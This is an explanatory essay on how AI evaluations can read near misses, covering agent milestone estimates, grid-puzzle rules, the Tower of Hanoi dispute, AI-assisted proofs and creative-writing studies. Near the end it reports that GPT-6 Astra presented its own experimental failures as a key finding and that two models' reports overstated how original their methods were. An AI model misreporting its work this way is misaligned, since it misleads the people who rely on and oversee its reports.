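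The maths result shows that a gain on one set of questions can hide a loss on another. Under a limit of 256 tokens, about two thirds of the model's replies were cut off, and these were rarely right. Claude therefore shortened the replies, which raised the score on practice questions. On a separate set of maths questions, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 19.9% with one edit and to 17.1% with another, because the shorter replies left out reasoning that the harder questions needed. A score that rises after a small intervention is thus better evidence of latent capability if the gain carries over to new questions under a different scoring rule.

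### How far is an agent from completing a task?

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measure how close a model comes to success partly for a practical reason. A model that works as an agent, using tools over many steps, may complete a hazardous task too rarely for ordinary testing to detect. If a task has three stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it completes the task once in 1,000 attempts on average, so there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts would all fail.

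Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe and test two methods that Google DeepMind researchers proposed for this problem in 2024. The first divides the task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from each milestone in turn, as if it had completed everything before, and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the second) × …

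In the example, each stage is 3.3 bits from success and the whole task is about 10 bits away. A few dozen attempts at each stage would give a rough estimate.

The second method uses an expert's choices. At every step the agent produces several possible actions, which the evaluator ranks by how probable the model considers them. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that is number *i* on the list, the method counts the expert's help as:

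log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits

Choosing the first action takes 1 bit, the second 2.6 bits and the third 3.6 bits. A task's distance is the total number of bits over the whole task, and a distance of *b* bits gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 2ᵇ.

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could complete often enough for them to measure the true success rate directly from 100 attempts. The table shows six of them.

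| Task | True success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-choice estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Solve a Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Modify a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval of the milestone estimate. The method worked well when the researchers counted only attempts that passed every milestone in the set order. But agents often reached the right result by another route, and the method gives no credit for that.

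The expert-choice method gave too low an estimate on all ten tasks because its formula counts an expert's approval as help. The doubling task has eight easy steps, and even an expert who accepts the first action every time adds 8 bits. That makes the estimate 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which is the figure in the table, although the model almost always completes the task. If nearly all the possible actions would make progress, choosing one of them gives the agent almost no information, so it should add close to zero bits.

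An agent may also fail every attempt at every stage of a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record can rule out. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If its true success rate at each stage were 8.8%, it would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so the record cannot rule out that rate at the 97.5% confidence level.

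The record's implications for a longer effort depend on whether a failure erases earlier progress. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record implies that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps each stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance stays below 1% for only up to ten attempts.

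These limits assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test. They also assume that the agent cannot bypass the milestones, although the agents in Højmark and colleagues' experiments often did.

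## Partly correct reasoning in puzzles and mathematics

Some of the agents in the milestone tests reached the right result by a route that the evaluators had not planned. The opposite also happens, when a model follows a sound route almost to the end and then gives a wrong answer. A score for final answers counts the first case as a success and the second as a failure. To find out what a nearly correct chain of reasoning reveals, researchers have to judge the method and the answer separately. For 347 × 286, which is 99,242, that gives four combinations:

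| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method | Long multiplication with no mistakes (99,242) | Long multiplication with a lost carry (99,142) |
| Unsound method | An estimate whose guessed digits happen to be right (99,242) | An estimate with one wrong guess (99,142) |

Each column contains the same number twice, so the answer alone cannot show which method produced it.

### Checking the rule as well as the answer

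In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their method and found all four combinations. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects.

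The models received the grids either as images or as text, with a number for each colour. They had to state the rule in words and produce the new grid, which counted as right only if every cell matched. The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples through some other pattern, or incorrect if it did not fit them.

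For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary. The rule fitted every example but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often, which happened to be right.

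These are the results with medium reasoning effort and access to the programming language Python:

| Model | Right grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People who saw the puzzles as images got 73% of the grids right, and only about 7% of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. On the text version, o3 got a similar share of grids right, but its accuracy overstated how often it had found the intended idea.

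When the puzzles were shown as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their answers understated how often they had found the rule. When Gemini stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong at least three quarters of the time. Part of the problem was that the models misread the images, often misjudging the size of the grid. At the same reasoning effort, o3 got 5.6% of the image puzzles right without Python and 29.2% with it, when it could use image-processing software. Many of these failures look like slips caused by an auxiliary factor, though exact-match scoring does not show how many of the wrong grids were nearly right.

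The rule a model states might not be the method it used. Beger and colleagues checked for this and found that the grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The comparison with people is less secure because about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and people who read the grids as numbers might also have noticed patterns in the numbers.

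A model may also use different methods on the same puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases. The method used in a single attempt can therefore differ from how a model usually solves a puzzle, even when the researchers check that method.

An unintended rule also isn't necessarily unsound. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the ones people are meant to find, not as incorrect. A better test of a rule is whether the solver succeeds on further grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, and gave each of 1,600 puzzles ten test grids. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

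If Qwen either had a puzzle's rule and applied it perfectly or lacked the rule and failed every grid, it would have completed 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would have completed only 1%. Its actual completion rate was between these two figures. On the puzzles it did not complete, it solved more than half of the grids on average. It may have had the right rule and often misapplied it (the slip reading), or had a wrong rule that often worked (the approximation reading). Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

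### Right answers from invalid steps

In written mathematics, an invalid step can produce a right answer. A pupil can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two 6s, but the same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4 when it should be 1/2.

Language models can also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In the dispute about reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues found that after training, only about 70% of a model's correct answers to a typical problem had fully valid reasoning. In *Faith and Fate*, when a trained GPT-3 correctly answered a multiplication problem of an unfamiliar size, its working usually contained at least one error.

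A solution with an invalid step can still reach the right answer. Two errors may cancel out, or the invalid step may not affect the result. The model may also have found the answer by another method and written working that it did not use. An error in the working therefore does not prove that the underlying method was unsound.

Some right answers also come from guesses, and their share depends on the type of question. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the other half end in a guess. On a question with four options, the guesses are right 25% of the time, so they produce 22% of all right answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, they produce about 0.1%. The shortcuts models actually use are right more often than blind guesses, so the true share could be much higher.

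### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Some puzzles avoid this difficulty because the answer is a list of steps, and a program can check each one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used four such puzzles to test reasoning models. It started one of the best-known arguments about whether such models reason at all.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

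The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Their accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder cases.

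Many of the failed solutions began with correct moves. In the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which requires 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 100. Whether that is a near miss depends on the measure, since about a hundred correct moves in a row is a long run but only a tenth of the solution.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet models scored zero for failing to solve it. Lawsen also argued that the larger Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one.

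Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Output limits also cannot explain the remaining Tower of Hanoi results, because most models collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would only explain an unfinished list of moves, not an illegal move at move 100.

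*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was asked for its Tower of Hanoi moves a few at a time, to keep each reply short, but it still struggled from around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

The River Crossing results were very different when the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty.

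### How much of the collapse could be slips?

A solution counts as right only if every move is valid, so errors accumulate as they do in long multiplications, where a 1% error rate per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and the same error rate produces a steep fall:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
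|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Someone who knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made a mistake once in a hundred moves would seem to lose the ability to solve it at about eight or nine disks. Failure late in a long solution therefore does not show that a model lacks the method. Asking the model for a few moves at a time does not remove this problem, because it still has to get all 255 moves right to move eight disks.

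DeepSeek-R1's results fit this explanation well. It solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which implies it got about 99.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles and have a more than 40% chance of failing 25 attempts in a row, so its drop to zero at nine disks needs no further explanation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Tower of Hanoi results are less consistent with a constant error rate per move. It solved the five-disk puzzle on almost every attempt, whereas a 1% error rate would have spoiled about a quarter of them. With eight disks, its first error typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2%. So its error rate seems to have risen with the number of disks. Claude may have been able to apply the general method but made more errors tracking larger stacks, or it may have relied on memorized solutions to small ones.

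Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, and it still collapsed. Unlucky sampling was therefore not the main cause, but greedy decoding can also repeat a slip. In the block-stacking puzzle, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at four blocks with greedy decoding but solved 44.1% of those puzzles with sampling, so it had an ability that greedy decoding hid.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though there were too few trials for a precise figure. This result and the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help both suggest that the models had the algorithm but had trouble carrying it out by hand over hundreds of moves. The programs are weaker evidence that a model could have worked out the method itself, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise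 and its solution is probably in the training data.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could do it. Lawsen thinks writing out thousands of moves tests "typing" more than reasoning. Having to write out long lists of moves is an auxiliary factor if the ability being tested is only devising a solution, but if it includes carrying out the solution reliably, the models lacked part of that ability.

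### Did success follow near misses in mathematics?

A proof is graded on its reasoning, so careful graders will not give full marks to an unsound argument that reaches a correct conclusion. Mathematics also provides a record of what happened after models failed, which can be used to test whether near misses reveal a nearly complete ability. If they do, success should tend to follow them.

In spring 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere had experts grade models' proofs on that year's US math olympiad, a six-problem exam for high-school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the 42 points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Olympiad graders give points for partial progress, so most of these failures were not near misses. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad,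 enough for a gold medal. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus describes his "intellectual whiplash" at seeing gold medals so soon after Apple's paper.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch, in June 2026. The count is uncertain because some proofs were borderline. The graders followed the practice of mathematics journals and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. They therefore counted as successes some near misses that would have failed by the exact standard of the Apple puzzles, where one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

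First Proof also offers a rare comparison between systems built on the same model. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems. The best system, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same model but let it consult others, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. The improvement suggests that ChatGPT had been close to solving at least one more problem, but the other models may have supplied ideas that ChatGPT would not have found.

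The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which describe how the prime numbers are distributed. It holds that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. On a second attempt, about 60 copies of Claude worked together for a day and a half. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

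Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not prove the hypothesis, because a proportion of 100% still allows exceptions. In the same sense, non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers, although there are infinitely many squares. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Claude had come two thirds of the way to a proof. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to one.

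On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had helped check the August result, released a proof that he had found while working with Claude. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI. A panel of expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

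The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the proof is correct and proves the right statement.

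This success also shows how a long chain of steps can be completed despite occasional errors. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would be right only about four times in a hundred million. A proof this long is possible because the checker rejects invalid steps until they are corrected. The models in the Apple study had no such checker, and one wrong move ended the attempt.

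The record in mathematics gives little support to the idea that near misses predict later success. Most failures on the US olympiad were not close, and Claude's August result was not a nearly finished proof, yet success followed both within months. To show that near misses predict success, researchers would have to classify many failures as close or distant when they occur, then compare how often the problems in each group are later solved. Looking back only from successes makes it too easy to find an earlier attempt that seems close.

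Later success is also weak evidence that the earlier models already had the capability, since developers and mathematicians helped close the gap. The systems that won gold medals were not the models that had failed the US exam, and developers had trained them further. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician also guided the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, beginning with a simpler mathematical setting, and said that Claude supplied an important idea near the end.

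Researchers could test that by giving the earlier models that failed the 2025 US olympiad more attempts and a program that checks proofs, without training them further. If those models then wrote complete proofs, many of their original failures were slips. If they still failed after thousands of attempts, the later systems had probably gained something the earlier ones lacked.

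## Near misses in creative work

A program can check every line of a proof, but not whether a short story works. A story also has no single right version. When a model answers 99,142 to 347 × 286, researchers know that the target was 99,242, but many different stories about a father and daughter at a restaurant would be acceptable.

In principle, a draft's distance from success is its distance from the nearest acceptable piece:

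distance(*x*) = min *d*(*x*, *y*) over all acceptable pieces *y*

In creative work, *x* is the draft, and *d* measures how much two pieces differ. But nobody can list all the acceptable pieces, and readers disagree about which are acceptable. A draft is also more likely to be close to an acceptable piece by chance when there are many of them. Researchers therefore measure other things.

### Ratings, edits and originality

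The most obvious substitute is to ask experts how good the piece is. Another is to have an editor make it acceptable and count the changes. That count is only an upper limit on how far the piece was from acceptable, because another editor might have needed fewer changes. Researchers can also measure how much the piece differs from existing work, since people expect creative work to be new.

Originality can conflict with the other two measures, as some extreme cases show:

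| Piece | Readers' ratings | Edits needed | Distance from existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forgotten masterpiece, copied | High | None | Zero |
| A well-told story with a borrowed plot | Fairly high | Few | Large in wording, small in plot |
| Random words | Very low | A complete rewrite | Very large |

A reader who doesn't recognise a masterpiece that the model has reproduced will give the model credit for it. Originality alone isn't evidence of capability either, because UNIFORM, the hypothetical program that picks tokens at random, would score higher on it than any novelist.

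The kind of newness a task requires also matters. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploring finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transforming changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples is Arnold Schoenberg's decision to write music without a home key. She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas new to history.

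People who see creative near misses as slips believe that training has pushed models towards safe and familiar output, so they show less creative ability than they have. Others believe that models recombine existing material fluently but do not produce anything both new and good.

### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can misjudge an idea that nobody has tried. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas from an earlier study in which experts had rated an AI system's research proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. All the proposals were in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text.

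Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out. Of the ideas, 24 came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

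| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. A stricter second panel would not explain this, because the human ideas' scores held steady on everything but the overall rating. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 ideas the difference could be due to chance.

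Scores before and after the ideas were tested were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting even tended to be less exciting afterwards. An expert's rating of an untested idea is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to good research.

These results favour the view that models recombine ideas fluently but go no further, at least for this older model. The proposals had the features reviewers look for, but the experiments exposed weaknesses that reviewers had missed. In Boden's terms, the results bear mainly on combining and exploring, since each project had to be feasible within three months using the field's existing tools.

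Replacing the experts with AI judges would probably make the ratings worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

### What editors change in AI prose

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) measured the editing needed to improve AI prose. They took paragraphs from published fiction and essays, wrote an instruction that could have produced each one, and gave the instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen professional writers then edited 1,057 of the models' paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits, seven to eight per paragraph, and sorted them into seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

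A single edit can add a lot, so a paragraph that needed only seven or eight edits was not necessarily a near miss. One of the paragraphs describes a father and daughter's regular visit to a Japanese restaurant, where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The edited version drops the chopsticks and the chef's twinkling eyes. It adds that the two have been coming for two years, since the mother died and the narrator became the only woman in her father's life.

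The model might have cut the chopsticks itself if someone had pointed out the cliché. The mother's death is a new idea that gives the paragraph its subject. Both count as edits, much as restoring a lost carry and supplying an unknown digit would each change one digit of a product. A fairer count would separate edits that remove or rephrase something from edits that add new content.

The researchers also showed models examples of the writers' edits, then asked them to find and rewrite the weak passages in other paragraphs. Expert readers preferred the model-edited versions to the originals. This gives some support to the slip reading, since the models could produce better prose than they had in their first drafts. However, the examples may have taught the models what to look for, and even with that help, readers still preferred the writers' edits.

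### Fine-tuning on an author's books

A later study gave a model much more help. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked writers with master's degrees in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

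Twenty-eight people with the same kind of writing degree and 516 other college graduates compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI text. The percentages for prompted models are approximate because they were converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
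|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| Other graduates | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The odds ratios can make preferences look stronger than they are. For trained writers judging fine-tuned style, the ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the AI text 74% of the time, or a little under three times as often as the human text. The ratio is higher because it divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text.

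Even before fine-tuning, the two groups of readers disagreed about which text was better. A trained writer could consider a prompted excerpt a clear failure while another graduate considered it a success. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the other graduates did.

Two details suggest that fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so the training removed habits that had made the text recognisable. Models trained on more text also did not do noticeably better, although the reported costs imply that the amount ranged from about 1 million to 11 million tokens per author. If the books had been teaching the model to write, more text would probably have helped more.

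But the instructions described the content of each excerpt in detail. The test therefore shows that the model can find good words for given material, but provides little evidence about whether it could have thought of the material itself. In Boden's sense, the model was exploring a style that somebody else created.

Ratings and originality conflict most directly when texts are rated for style. A model that reproduced a page of Han Kang would get a perfect score, so doing better on this measure means moving closer to existing work. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the fine-tuned text as non-verbatim, but a text can take its voice, rhythm and favourite images from an author without copying sentences. The human writers were also imitating, so the comparison does not show how the model would do against their own best work.

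### Variety that training suppresses

Models often give nearly the same joke or story opening each time someone asks for one. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for making outputs more varied, calls this mode collapse and notes that it makes rare but better outputs harder to find by resampling.

One explanation is that the people who rate models' answers during training prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Suppose that raters reward a text *y* for its quality and add a bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before this training. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, with a strength β. The ideal result of the training is then:

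P(*y*) after ∝ P(*y*) before^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(*y*)/β)

If several texts are equally good, the quality term makes no difference between them, but the exponent still favours the most common. Here are five equally good jokes, with invented starting probabilities and α/β set to 2:

| Joke | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 67% |
| B | 30% | 28% |
| C | 15% | 3.5% |
| D | 10% | 1% |
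| E | 5% | 0.1% |

In a hundred attempts, the original model would almost certainly tell joke E at least once, while the trained model would have only a 12% chance of doing so. The trained model can still tell the joke, but resampling would usually not produce it.

Verbalized Sampling can recover such answers without further training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one according to those probabilities. Asking for five jokes helps because the most typical reply is then a list of different jokes rather than one familiar joke. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly.

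The method's benefit seems to come mostly from asking for a list, not from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers at once, using questions that have many. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked only for the answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively.

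Either way, the variety came from the model, because a request for a list contains no jokes. This is good evidence that ordinary prompting understates the range of what models can write. It is weaker evidence of hidden quality, since a longer list may contain no better joke. Some of the lost variety may also be harder to recover. *PRISM* cites research that traces the loss partly to models' learned parameters, as well as to how developers sample from them.

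### How much of a text already exists

Lu and colleagues, in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), measured originality by trying to rebuild texts from pieces of existing ones. Their program searches a large collection of web text for runs of words that also appear in the text under test, then calculates the share of the tested text's words that fall outside these runs. Suppose the sentence is "At the end of the day, the fox returned the violin", and only its first six words occur together elsewhere. If a match must be at least five words long, five of the eleven words are new, or 45%. If the minimum is seven, all eleven are new. The Creativity Index adds up the results for a range of minimum lengths.

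Professional authors scored 66.2% higher on average than language models, which suggests that models depend more on existing phrases. But training the models to follow instructions and suit human preferences had lowered their scores by 30.1% on average. Training that suppressed originality therefore explains part of the gap, as the slip reading would predict, but probably not all of it.

The index measures only wording, so a model would score well if it retold the plot of *Hamlet* in new sentences or wrote nonsense. The index cannot show whether a text combines ideas in a new way, and it is even less suited to detecting whether a text transforms the rules.

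### A refuted conjecture and unfinished research

Two results from late 2026 seem to point in opposite directions. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing hypotheses in computer science, using an algorithm that Claude had discovered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the standard method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. For decades nobody had lowered either exponent. Computer scientists hypothesized that nobody could, and used these hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard. The new algorithms lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

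The improvement is tiny. For a billion numbers, and ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save less than 2% of the steps. But the hypothesis ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even this small one fully answers the question.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude to verify and improve cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, in one session of 16 million tokens with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

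Most of the components already existed. Earlier researchers had proved that a faster way to calculate selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, calculates every entry. The new algorithm modifies this method to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries, and the proof shows that few operations remain.

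Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches themselves with other identities, without success. In hindsight their attempts look like near misses, because they applied the right strategy to the wrong identity, but they had no way of knowing that then.

In Boden's terms, the discovery combines known results and explores what an old method can do. It overturned two assumptions, but it used the field's existing tools, so it isn't a clear case of transformation. It does show that recombination can produce something no one had produced before.

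The other result comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of its employees. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

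In Epoch's October results, reported in Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The two best systems met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest.

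Epoch has also tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to develop a new training technique. The benchmark was a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, so the task required an idea new to the model, though not to history. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models' reports overstated how original their methods were.

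Newer models that seemed to have memorised the published technique still fell short of its results, so lacking the idea was not the only reason models failed. Si and colleagues' results suggest a similar weakness, because the AI-generated ideas in their study looked strong until somebody carried them out.

Epoch's results favour the view that models recombine and stop short, while the 3SUM result shows that at least one model can go further. However, the 3SUM model was unreleased, and a single success doesn't show how many similar sessions produced nothing. Neither result tests whether training had suppressed the models' creativity, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

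The tasks also differ in how easily a model can recognise success. A failed proof can expose a bad algorithm, but in a research report the model has to judge for itself which result matters. Prompts that restore variety would give it more ideas to choose from, but a model that prefers its own weaker work would still often choose the wrong one.
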